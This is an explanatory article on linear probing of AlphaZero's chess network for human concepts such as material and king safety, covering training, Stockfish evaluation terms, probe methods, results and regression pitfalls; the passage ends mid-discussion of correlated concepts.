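# Linear probing of AlphaZero's chess evaluation for human concepts

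## What are AlphaZero's value head, Stockfish's evaluation terms and a linear probe?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that the trained program played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none.

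AlphaZero's only outside feedback on its play was the result of each game. Nobody told it that a queen is worth more than a knight, or that a king without pawns in front of it is in danger. Yet the number it outputs for a position, its estimate of how the game will end, seems to rise and fall with material (the total worth of each side's pieces), king safety and mobility (how many squares the pieces can reach), which human players have discussed for centuries. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines how close this match is. The team, from DeepMind and Google, included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They took many of their human concepts from Stockfish, whose programmers had already written them as formulas.

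### The network

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search that uses it. Given a position, the network's policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and its value head gives a number between -1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

A position enters the network as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Fourteen grids describe a single position. Twelve of these use ones and zeros to mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and two record repeated positions. The stack contains eight such sets, one for the current position and one for each of the seven before it. The last seven grids hold castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. The board always faces the player to move, so the grids separate that player's pieces from the opponent's rather than White's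 from Black's. The input doesn't include piece values or a measure of king safety.

Twenty layers then transform this input one after another. Each layer produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, called its activations, with 256 for each square of the board. The layers are "residual", which means that each one adds a correction to the previous layer's activations and sets any negative result to zero. Small filters compute the correction by combining the numbers on a square with those on the squares around it. Because the filters reach only neighbouring squares, information about a bishop in one corner takes several layers to reach the opposite corner. Researchers looking for a concept may therefore find it in layer 10 even if layer 2 could not yet compute it.

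Both heads take the activations of layer 20 as input. The policy head outputs 4,672 numbers, one for each of 73 ways of moving a piece from each of the 64 squares. The value head reduces the activations to a single number and passes it through tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between -1 and +1.

### Terminal reward and value estimate

When a chess game ends, the rules give it a score *z*, the terminal reward, of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or -1 for a loss. The value head's output *v* is an estimate of *z* made during the game. Silver and colleagues write this as *v* ≈ E[*z* | *s*], the average result to expect from position *s*. If games from a position end in a win 50 percent of the time, a draw 30 percent and a loss 20 percent, the correct value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, although no single game can score 0.3.

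Being a rook ahead earns no terminal reward. It raises *v* only to the extent that players who are a rook ahead go on to win. The reward stays the same throughout training, while *v* changes with every update to the network. The correct *v* for a position can also shift as play improves, because it depends on the results of games AlphaZero plays against itself.

Training runs as a loop. The current network plays both sides of a game, and before each move the tree search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, favouring moves that the search has rarely tried, that the policy head rates as likely, and that have led to high values so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search averages the value into the moves that led there. After 800 simulations, the moves' shares of the visits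 form a new set of move probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move.

Each position from a finished game then comes with two targets, the result *z* and the search's probabilities π. The network's parameters θ change in small steps so as to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where **p** is the policy head's output. The first term penalises the value head for missing the result. The middle term penalises the policy head for differing from the search, and the last one keeps the parameters from growing too large. No term mentions material or king safety. Nor does the result *z* appear in the policy head's part of the loss: winning and losing affect the policy head by way of the search, which leans on the value head.

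McGrath and colleagues ran this loop for 1,000,000 steps. The original run had 700,000 steps and took nine hours and 44 million games. Each step used 4,096 positions from the latest million. After every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and used the newest copy to generate the next games. The checkpoints let researchers compare the network at different stages of training.

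The value head is trained only on game results, but many of those results depended on the network's own estimates. In 80 percent of the self-play games, a side resigned as soon as the value estimate put its expected score at 5 percent or less, so many of the recorded losses came from resignation rather than checkmate. The other 20 percent were played to the end.

### Stockfish's handwritten evaluation

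Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine. Its 2016 version, Stockfish 8, evaluated positions very differently from AlphaZero. Its programmers chose features that human players consider important and weighted each one through a mixture of manual and automatic tuning, and the engine added up the results. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Reykjavík University, describes the terms of a later version of this evaluation, which closely resemble those of Stockfish 8. The terms are measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. Material can run into the thousands, king safety and passed pawns into the hundreds, and the remaining terms are usually smaller.

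Some of the names explain themselves and others need a gloss:

- Material adds up the values of the pieces.
- Imbalance adjusts for combinations of pieces, such as a bonus for owning both bishops.
- Mobility depends on the number of squares that the pieces attack.
- King safety takes in the enemy pieces that attack squares near the king, the pawns that shelter it and several other penalties.
- Threats covers undefended pieces and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable.
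- Space counts safe squares behind the centre, on the four middle files.
- Passed pawns rewards pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, and the bonus grows as they near promotion.

Further terms assess the pawn structure and the placement of knights, bishops, rooks and queens.

Each term has one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, because an exposed king is a serious problem while the queens are on the board but often an asset once they are gone. Stockfish uses the remaining pieces to estimate how far the game has progressed and blends the two values accordingly. The numbers in the following example are invented. White is to move, positive numbers favour White, and the position counts as three quarters middlegame and one quarter endgame.

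| Term | Middlegame value | Endgame value | Blended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | +100 | +120 | +105 |
| Mobility | −20 | −12 | −18 |
| King safety | −80 | −8 | −62 |
| Threats | −16 | −8 | −14 |
| Space | +8 | 0 | +6 |
| Passed pawns | +12 | +60 | +24 |
| **Total** | **+4** | **+152** | **+41** |

White is a pawn up but has a weak king, and the formula gives White an advantage of about two fifths of a pawn. The middlegame values alone would make the position level, while the endgame values alone would put White a pawn and a half ahead.

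The formula is reliable only in quiet positions, where no captures or checks are pending. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen up and the sum is badly wrong, so Stockfish first plays out the captures with a small extra search and evaluates the resulting position. AlphaZero has no extra search of this kind, so its value head also has to evaluate positions in the middle of an exchange. A Stockfish score measures an advantage in pawns, whereas AlphaZero's value is an expected result, which an extra rook hardly changes when the game is already won.

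In August 2020, Stockfish added a neural network that evaluates positions from basic inputs, as its *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. Both kinds of evaluation were available for a time, but version 16.1 removed the handwritten one altogether. The Stockfish 8 terms are best understood as a precise record of what human experts believed about chess positions in 2016. They are not the best available judgement of those positions, and a strong network's evaluation need not match them in every detail.

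### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's program, so outside researchers mostly work on Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source recreation. Like AlphaZero, Leela plays games against itself using tree search, then trains its policy head to match the search's visit counts and its value head to predict each game's outcome.

Leela's network began with convolutional layers like AlphaZero's and is now a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It processes a position as 64 tokens, one for each square, much as a language model processes a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Within a single layer, information from any square can reach every other square. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a version with 15 layers and 768 activations per square, or 49,152 per layer.

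Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared a transformer of 191 million parameters with a convolutional network of about the same size that Leela had used in tournaments. Leela gained over 100 Elo points with the transformer. A 100-point lead means scoring about 64 percent against the weaker player. They trained the transformer on stored games from an earlier Leela run instead of taking it through the whole self-play loop, and kept only games from after that run's strength had levelled off. Its early checkpoints therefore learned from expert play, whereas AlphaZero's learned from games that were close to random. This difference matters for any comparison of how the two networks develop.

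Leela's value head also has a different output. According to Leela Chess Zero's documentation, the older "classical" format gave a single number through tanh, as AlphaZero does, and the current one gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives the same kind of number as AlphaZero's. The three probabilities can't be recovered from that number, because a quiet position with win, draw and loss chances of 40, 50 and 10 percent and a wild one with 55, 20 and 25 percent both give 0.3.

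### Concepts, linear probes and value regressions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, fixed in advance, that assigns a number to a position. It can be as simple as whether the player to move has both bishops, coded as 1 or 0, or as complex as Stockfish's king safety score. They used 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, counting the versions for each side and each phase of the game separately, and wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and isolated pawns. A concept's value depends only on the position, so it is the same for every network and every checkpoint.

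They then fitted two kinds of simple model, which are easy to confuse because concepts appear in both.

A linear probe predicts a concept from activations. It multiplies each of the 16,384 activations **z** of one layer by a coefficient and adds everything up:

predicted concept = **w** · **z** + *b*

For yes/no concepts, another function turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on 30,000 others. Because every checkpoint used the same positions, any change in accuracy between checkpoints must come from the network.

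The researchers kept the probe simple because a more powerful model could compute king safety itself from the locations of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero. For the same reason, and to avoid fitting noise, they added a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero, so that a probe uses only a small part of the layer.

The score for a numerical concept is r², the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts on unseen positions:

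r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. If king safety scores had a variance of 900 and the probe's average squared error were 225, r² would be 0.75.

A value regression predicts the value head's output from concepts and never looks at activations. For a list of concept values **c**, the model is

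predicted value = tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

with tanh there to keep the prediction on AlphaZero's scale. The coefficients are the concept weights. In the main version **c** holds six Stockfish 8 terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation, its typical spread across positions, which makes the weights comparable. Suppose material had a weight of 0.6 and mobility 0.3, again with invented numbers and with *b* at zero. A player one standard deviation ahead in material and half a standard deviation behind in mobility would get tanh(0.6 − 0.15), or about 0.42. Fitting the model afresh at each checkpoint yields a history of the weights.

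A linear probe and a value regression can give different results for the same concept. A probe may recover the number of pawns almost perfectly from a layer even if that number has little effect on the value head. King safety may receive a large weight in a value regression because it correlates with something else the network computes, even if no linear probe can recover it from any layer.

AlphaZero's concept weights shift during training, and this has two possible explanations. The network may have a single stable objective, the expected result of the game, which it estimates more accurately as it trains. Or it may hold a changing collection of heuristics, such as "keep the king sheltered", that usually help to win, with no internal representation of winning itself. We would expect the weights to shift in either case, so telling the two apart requires evidence about what the network computes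 as well as what its output correlates with.

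## Which human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, and when do they appear?

Linear probes can recover many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations, at least approximately. Many of these concepts are hard to recover until about 32,000 training steps, roughly 3 percent of the way through training, and then quickly become much easier to recover. In the trained network, probe accuracy usually rises over the first ten of the twenty layers and then levels off. McGrath and colleagues fitted these probes for 93 Stockfish 8 terms and 116 concepts of their own, with one probe per concept at each layer and at the raw input, for a total of 4,389 probes per checkpoint.

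### Fitting and scoring the probes

The researchers collected every position from 100,000 randomly chosen human games in the ChessBase archive, removed duplicates and sampled from the rest. For numerical concepts such as mobility, they used 30,000 positions, separate from those for fitting and testing, to set the strength of the penalty on the coefficients. The three sets total 160,000 positions, fewer than two per game on average, so a test position is rarely within a move or two of one used for fitting.

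For yes/no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Most positions contain no mate threat, for example, so in an unbalanced sample a probe that always predicted "no" would be right most of the time. Some concepts are so rare that balancing left less training data, with 50,363 positions in the smallest case.

Each probe's coefficients minimise

average squared error + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … )

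where the *w*s are the coefficients, one for each activation in the layer, and λ sets the price of using them. Statisticians call this an L1 penalty.

Because the penalty uses absolute values, it pushes coefficients all the way to zero. Raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the error by more than that. A penalty on squared coefficients would add just 0.0001λ for the same step, and nearly every activation would end up with a small nonzero coefficient. With λ at zero, the probe could use all 16,384 activations, including many that match the concept only by chance in the training positions. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, comparing how well probes with different penalties did on positions held out from the fitting.

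Numerical concepts receive an r² score. For yes/no concepts, the score is

2 × (share of correct answers) − 1

so that guessing, which is right half the time, scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that answers 75 percent of positions correctly scores 0.5. This isn't the same as an r² of 0.5, so comparing the two kinds of concept by their scores can mislead. Comparing the same concept across layers or checkpoints is safe.

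### What the layers add to the raw input

The network's input contains the whole position, which is enough to compute king safety exactly. Each layer only transforms the numbers it receives, so the layers cannot add information about king safety, but they can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that an enemy rook stands in one of the two bottom corners of an otherwise open board, and the player's king stands in one of the two top corners. Each piece is then on either the a-file or the h-file (the first and last columns), and the king is in check only if both are on the same file. A probe of the raw input has one coefficient for each piece on each square, and we can call the ones that matter here *r*ₐ and *r*ₕ for the rook and *k*ₐ and *k*ₕ for the king. The four possible positions get these scores:

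| | King on the a-file | King on the h-file |
|---|---|---|
| **Rook on the a-file** | *r*ₐ + *k*ₐ (check) | *r*ₐ + *k*ₕ (no check) |
| **Rook on the h-file** | *r*ₕ + *k*ₐ (no check) | *r*ₕ + *k*ₕ (check) |

The probe's outputs for the two checks add up to *r*ₐ + *r*ₕ + *k*ₐ + *k*ₕ, and so do its outputs for the two positions without check. So no choice of coefficients can put both checks above a threshold and both other positions below it. If some layer has an activation that is large whenever a rook attacks the king, a probe of that layer needs only one coefficient.

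McGrath and colleagues describe this using "predictive V-information", which measures how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from a set of numbers. If the observer can only take weighted sums, this measure is proportional to the r² of the best weighted sum. A rise in r² from layer 2 to layer 8 means that the layers in between have made more of the concept accessible to that observer.

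The raw input serves as a control. If a probe does just as well on the input as on layer 10, the network has not made the concept more readable. A second control is the network at training step 0, when its parameters are still random. Random layers also combine the input, and with thousands of activations, some of the combinations may happen to track a concept. Accuracy from the input and from the untrained network was low in many of the plots, so the later gains there must come from training.

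Without the untrained control, a concept that probes could detect before training can look as if the network learned it. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on miniature chess boards and probed them in the same way. In their network for a 6 × 6 board, probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate before training began. They attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which carry the input forward through the layers.

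McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere. This control is weaker than the other two because nothing in a position can predict a random label, so any probe should fail on unseen positions. A score above zero would have revealed a mistake, such as test positions leaking into the training data.

### Accuracy by layer and training step

For each concept, the researchers plotted probe accuracy against layer and training step. They call these "what–when–where plots" because each shows what the concept is, and when in training and where in the network it becomes readable. The two controls, the raw input at layer 0 and the untrained network at step 0, lie along the edges of each plot.

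In many of the plots, accuracy stays low at every layer until around 32,000 steps, when the network has trained on about 131 million sampled positions, many of them repeats. Later in training, accuracy rises steeply with depth, then flattens, typically past layer 10. The researchers infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by about its midpoint, and that the later layers either select moves or compute features not on the list of concepts.

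Stockfish's total score, the sum of all its terms, follows this pattern. McGrath and colleagues reported in their preprint that, from 64,000 training steps onwards, probes predict it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. The probe's typical error is then less than half the score's typical spread. If that spread were two pawns either side of the average (an invented figure), the typical error would be less than one pawn. That is accurate enough to tell who is winning in most lopsided positions, but an error close to one pawn is large in a close game.

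Probe accuracy for mate threats keeps rising through the later layers instead of levelling off at the midpoint. A mate threat means the opponent could deliver checkmate in one move, which depends on where the opponent's pieces can go as well as where they are now. McGrath and colleagues take the continued rise as a sign that the network represents some direct consequences of the opponent's possible moves.

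Linear probes cannot detect several pawn concepts in AlphaZero's activations at any layer or checkpoint. AlphaZero may not use these concepts as humans define them, or it may represent them in a form that the probes cannot detect.

In an online discussion of the paper by McGrath and colleagues, one commenter said it would have been a shock if AlphaZero's internals had borne no relation to human chess concepts, given how long people have studied the game. The commenter also pointed out that the scores fall far short of an r² of 1, which leaves much of the network's computation unexplained. Some of it may have no human explanation. Databases of perfect endgame play contain many moves that fit no known principle and are justified only because they work. One of the researchers said the paper's aim was to study whether such a network can be interpreted in principle.

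A low r² could also come from the target, which is Stockfish's score. Where that score describes a position poorly, it may be harder to predict from the activations of a network that evaluates positions more accurately.

### The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score

McGrath and colleagues looked for a pattern in the worst mistakes of the most accurate probe for Stockfish's total score, the one at layer 10 after a million training steps. They examined the 0.05 percent of test positions with the largest squared error, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

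*ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero*, a forum post about the paper, quotes the researchers as saying that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, which means they had not searched for a striking example.

The queen captures happen in the middle of exchanges. If Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's in return, Stockfish's formula scores Black as a queen ahead. In a real game, Stockfish doesn't rely on that score because it runs an extra search for captures.

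AlphaZero's network has to account for unfinished exchanges itself, because a simulation in the tree search can stop in the middle of one and pass that position to the value head. If the value head treated Black as a queen ahead when White was about to recapture, the search would include a badly wrong value in the averages it uses to choose a move. Training therefore favours a network that takes the recapture into account, and the probe, which predicts from the network's activations, gives White a better score than Stockfish's formula does. This explanation is a hypothesis from McGrath and colleagues, who describe the effect as a minimal form of look-ahead.

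A simpler explanation could account for part of the pattern. The L1 penalty shrinks coefficients, which pulls a probe's predictions towards the average, so its largest errors tend to fall on positions with extreme scores. In human games, a player who has lost a queen for nothing usually resigns, so many of the positions in which one side is a queen ahead must come from the middle of an exchange. A probe that merely underestimated extreme scores would therefore also make large errors on these positions. We could separate the two explanations by comparing positions with equal Stockfish scores, some with a recapture available and some without. If the activations reflect the recapture, the error should be much larger where one is available.

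Either way, the errors show that an r² of 1 would be undesirable, because a network whose activations matched Stockfish's formula perfectly would misjudge positions in the middle of an exchange.

### Concepts that fade in later layers

Threats, material and imbalance, three Stockfish terms, are easiest to read in the earlier layers and become harder to read in later ones. For material, this decline begins after about 100,000 training steps. Stockfish's version of threats becomes easier to read as AlphaZero improves, then harder as it improves further. Probes can recover imbalance from early layers but not from layer 20, which provides the value head's input. McGrath and colleagues note that this fits their value regression, in which imbalance has almost no weight.

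It is more puzzling that material becomes less readable before the value head, because the value regression gives it a large weight. But the value head needs only an overall evaluation, which the network can compute from material and other features before the last layer. Suppose one position has an extra knight and an exposed king, another has level material and a safe king, and both are worth 0.3. The evaluation alone doesn't distinguish them. Once the network has computed it, later layers can reuse the activations that held the material count, for example to choose a move.

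For threats, a difference in definition seems at least as likely to explain the falling r². Stockfish scores threats by fixed rules, and a strong network may have a better measure of which threats are serious. The more the two measures differ, the less accurately a probe can predict Stockfish's score from the network's activations. The fall would then reflect an improvement in how AlphaZero evaluates threats rather than the loss of the concept.

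The later layers may hold something other than these concepts. To look for it without a list of human concepts, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. They could interpret some of the patterns, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. A follow-up paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, argues that studying the network through human concepts limits researchers to the knowledge that humans and the machine share. It therefore searches AlphaZero for concepts that humans may not have.

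*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found a similar decline with depth in a chess-playing transformer, where probes for human concepts were up to 85 percent accurate in early layers and less accurate in deeper ones.

### How a sparse probe can miss a concept

A low score may also come from the probe. Because of its L1 penalty, the probe is better at detecting concepts that a layer stores in a few activations, and it can miss concepts spread over many squares.

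For example, a probe might predict the difference between the two sides' pawn counts. Pawns can stand on 48 squares, so a probe of the raw input needs 48 coefficients of +1 for one side and 48 of −1 for the other, which gives a penalty of 96λ. If a later layer has gathered the difference into a single activation, the probe needs only one coefficient of 1, and the penalty is λ. Both probes would be perfect without a penalty, but the penalty shrinks the coefficients of the raw-input probe and may reduce those for squares where pawns rarely stand to zero. This lowers the probe's score, although the raw input contains exactly the same information. The score could also fall at a late layer if that layer spread out a count that an earlier one had gathered.

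Probes are even more likely to miss patterns that can occur anywhere on the board. AlphaZero's filters apply the same computation to every square, so the network would most naturally represent a pinned pawn by marking its square. A probe then needs a separate coefficient for each square. The smallest of the yes/no datasets has about 25,000 positive examples. If they were spread evenly over 48 squares, each square would account for about 520, or 1 percent of the training data. A coefficient that helps in 1 percent of positions may not reduce the average error enough to outweigh the penalty for using it, even if the activation identifies the pin perfectly. This could be why several pawn concepts never became readable, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

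Cross-validation reduces this problem. If a concept requires hundreds of coefficients, probes with a small λ will do better on the held-out positions, so the researchers will choose one. This should work well for pawn counts, where the relation is exact and there is plenty of data. It helps less with rare patterns, because a small λ also lets the probe fit coincidences.

A probe needs far fewer weights to detect a signal spread evenly over the board if it treats squares and activations separately. One of the probes in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* first combines all of the transformer's tokens, using one weight per token, and then combines the resulting numbers into a probability. On a layer of AlphaZero's size, this would take 64 weights for the squares and 256 for the activations, or 320 instead of 16,384. The study still found an overall decline with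 depth, which suggests that sparsity is not the whole reason for it, at least in that network.

The choice of positions could also affect the scores. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which used similar probes on AlphaZero agents that play the board game Hex, points out that positions from human chess games lie outside what AlphaZero encountered in training. The mismatch is probably greatest at the early checkpoints, whose own games were close to random. Some of the low probe accuracy at those checkpoints may come from unfamiliar positions rather than a missing concept.

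### Comparing the timing with AlphaZero's play

If AlphaZero acquires much of its basic chess knowledge soon after 32,000 training steps, its play should change at about the same time. McGrath and colleagues tested this by having checkpoints play each other in 100-game matches. The 32,000-step checkpoint beat the 16,000-step one in every game. The 64,000-step checkpoint then beat the 32,000-step one in 79 games, drew 20 and lost one.

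Kramnik studied these games before seeing the other results. He judged that the 16,000-step network had only a crude grasp of material and often came out behind in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step network valued material soundly. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety. The 32,000-step network underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, he again saw the main improvement in king safety, as the network got better at judging which attacks would succeed. Kramnik's judgement is subjective, but it is independent of the probes and puts the concepts in a plausible order.

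The policy head's opening moves changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps it gave about equal probability to all first moves, even bad ones. It then quickly began to favour the standard ones, and the advance of the king's pawn became an established choice within about 10,000 steps. Black has 20 possible replies to that move, and the four most popular among human players rose from 20 percent of the policy head's probability to 80 percent between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The researchers suggest that the network can recognise good openings only once it has the relevant concepts. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't establish that the concepts caused the change.

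### Repeating the experiment

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from different random parameters, in case the first run was unusual, and made a second full set of plots. They report no conflict between the two sets. However, preferred moves could differ between runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main third moves that experts now consider equally good. After a million steps, two of four training runs gave one move a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the other move 86 to 89 percent. The general course of learning seems to be more repeatable than the choice between two good moves.

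Outside researchers can't check the AlphaZero results directly because, according to the journal version of the paper, sharing the program, its parameters or its activations was technically infeasible. Hammersborg and Strümke instead trained their own agents from scratch on boards small enough for a university budget. One agent played 25,000 games on a 4 × 5 board and the other played 200,000 on a 6 × 6 board. The researchers probed for four yes/no concepts during training: material advantage, a threat to the opponent's queen, a threat of checkmate, and being in check. Human games don't exist for these boards, so they used positions from games between the agents' checkpoints, with some random moves added for variety.

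On the 4 × 5 board, material advantage became readable first, then the threat to the queen at around 30 of 100 training iterations, and the threat of checkmate at around 50. Hammersborg and Strümke explain this order by how weak players win. When both sides move almost at random, the one with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance, so material predicts the result long before subtler features do. AlphaZero's games at 16,000 and 32,000 steps are consistent with this explanation.

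Surprisingly, probes could barely detect being in check at any point in training on the 4 × 5 board, although the agent drew almost all its games, which is the correct result with best play. On the 6 × 6 board, the concept became steadily easier to detect. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the smaller board offers too few moves for the concept to be worth representing. Low scores are easy to overinterpret, because an agent can handle checks well without a representation that a linear probe can find.

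The pair later extended the method to full-size chess in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), which applies the same kind of concept detection to large open-source models, including Leela.

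## How much of AlphaZero's value output do human concepts explain, and how do their weights shift?

Human concepts explain part of AlphaZero's value output, but how large a part is unknown because McGrath and colleagues did not report how closely their regressions predict AlphaZero's actual values. In those regressions, material gains a substantial weight first, and king safety, threats and mobility follow at around 32,000 training steps.

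### Fitting the value regression

At each checkpoint, the researchers used 100,000 positions to find the weights **w** and the constant *b* that bring the prediction, tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*), as close as possible to the value head's output *v*. The largest version has only six weights and one constant, so it is unlikely to fit noise in 100,000 positions.

The value head also ends with tanh, so the weighted sum corresponds to the number AlphaZero computes just before applying tanh. If AlphaZero computed that number as a weighted sum of these concepts, the regression could reproduce its output perfectly.

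Because tanh flattens at both ends, the same advantage counts for less when a player is already winning. Adding 0.3 to the sum raises the predicted value from 0 to 0.29 when the sum is 0, but only from 0.91 to 0.95 when the sum is 1.5.

McGrath and colleagues chose the weights by minimising the average absolute error, |prediction − *v*|. They explain in their preprint that they decided against the more usual squared error because it underestimated the piece weights.

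Unfinished exchanges may be the reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side is a queen ahead in 100 positions. In 80 of them the lead is real and *v* is 0.9. In the other 20 the opponent is about to recapture and *v* is 0. A model based only on piece counts has to predict the same value for all 100. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.72, and absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.9. With *b* at zero, the queen's weight would have to be 0.91 to produce the mean and 1.47 to produce the median.

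Absolute error therefore better estimates a queen's value in a typical position, but only because it largely disregards the positions that the piece count mispredicts, so the weights can look sensible even if the model fails badly in a sizeable minority of cases.

### Piece values

In the simplest version, **c** contains the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers used only positions where at least one difference was not zero. When all five are zero, the model predicts tanh(*b*) whatever the weights are, so such positions can't help determine the weights.

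The researchers then divided each weight by the pawn's to express it in pawns, the unit chess players use when they say a rook is worth five. After about 128,000 training steps, roughly an eighth of the total, the ratios approach the conventional piece values. The researchers repeated the analysis on three training runs.

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) lists several piece-value systems that players have proposed over the centuries, along with values that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero in 2020 by a similar method.

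| System | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modenese school, 18th century | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Larry Kaufman, 2022 (middlegame, queens on the board) | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Derived from AlphaZero, 2020 | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

The rook is the only piece whose AlphaZero value lies outside the range of the two human systems in the table.

This agreement doesn't tell us much about how AlphaZero works internally. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Pav supported traditional piece values using logistic regression on a large sample of online games. Logistic regression is nearly the same model, since

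(1 + tanh *x*) / 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

and the right-hand side is the logistic function. Any output that estimates game results reasonably well should yield roughly these ratios, however the network arrives at it.

Dividing by the pawn weight also hides information, as the following example shows with invented weights and *b* set to zero. The player to move has an extra rook, and the opponent has an extra knight and pawn.

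| | Original weights | Doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn weight | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Knight weight | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Rook weight | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Knight in pawns | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Rook in pawns | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted sum for the position | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Advantage in pawns | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Predicted value | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Both sets of weights put the player nine tenths of a pawn ahead, but the doubled set predicts a much better result. The published ratios would be identical for both, so they can't show whether AlphaZero came to predict a win more confidently from a small material lead. The ratios are also unreliable at the very start of training, when the pawn weight is close to zero and dividing by it magnifies small errors.

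### Six Stockfish terms

The other main version replaces the piece counts with six Stockfish 8 terms. The preprint and the 2022 journal article describe the resulting curves differently:

| Concept | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Used from about 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Used from about 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps and rise substantially from 32,000 |
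| Space | Late and weak | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Slightly negative and negligible | Briefly above or below zero at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

Much of the disagreement between the versions probably comes from measuring different things. In the article, McGrath and colleagues tested whether each weight was statistically different from zero, using a 95 percent confidence level and three training runs. A weight can pass this test and still be tiny. If the three runs gave space a weight of 0.019, 0.020 and 0.021 (invented figures), we could be confident that the weight was above zero, but a one-standard-deviation advantage in space would raise the predicted value by only 0.02. So space could be detectable at 2,000 steps and still contribute little to the predicted value until much later.

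The larger changes occur in the same order in both versions. The weight of material grows first, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps according to the journal article, and is refined afterwards. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility increase substantially from 32,000 steps, about when probes begin to recover many concepts from the activations.

The researchers did not convert these six weights into ratios, so AlphaZero's overall confidence affects their size. If AlphaZero became surer of the result in every position, all six would grow together, as in the doubling example. But confidence alone can't explain why the weight for material rises before the weight for king safety, so the relative importance of the concepts in the regression must also change.

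### What a concept weight measures

Dividing each term by its standard deviation makes its weight the effect of a typical difference in the concept. That effect depends on how much the concept varies as well as on how strongly the value responds to it:

standardised weight = weight per centipawn × standard deviation in centipawns

Suppose the standard deviation is 300 centipawns for material and 60 for king safety (again invented numbers), and a centipawn of either adds 0.002 to the weighted sum. Material then gets a weight of 0.6 and king safety a weight of 0.12. A centipawn of each has the same effect on the value output, but material appears five times as important because the players in the sample differ more in material.

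A different sample of positions would give the concepts different weights, even for the same network. For example, king safety varies less in endgames, so a sample with more endgames would tend to give it a smaller weight. This matters less when comparing checkpoints on the same sample.

Correlated concepts are harder to deal with, because they can trade weight with each other. Leave tanh aside for a moment and suppose that AlphaZero's evaluation depends on a single feature that isn't on the list, such as whether an attack will succeed. Let this feature have a correlation of 0.6 with king safety and 0.6 with threats, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. A least-squares regression on both gives each a weight of

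0.6 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4.

If we removed threats from the list, king safety's weight would rise to 0.6, even though the network would be the same. In this example, the network computes neither concept.

Correlation can even reverse a sign. Imagine two concepts with a correlation of 0.9, one correlated 0.6 with the evaluation and the other 0.5. The regression gives the weaker one a weight of

(0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.21

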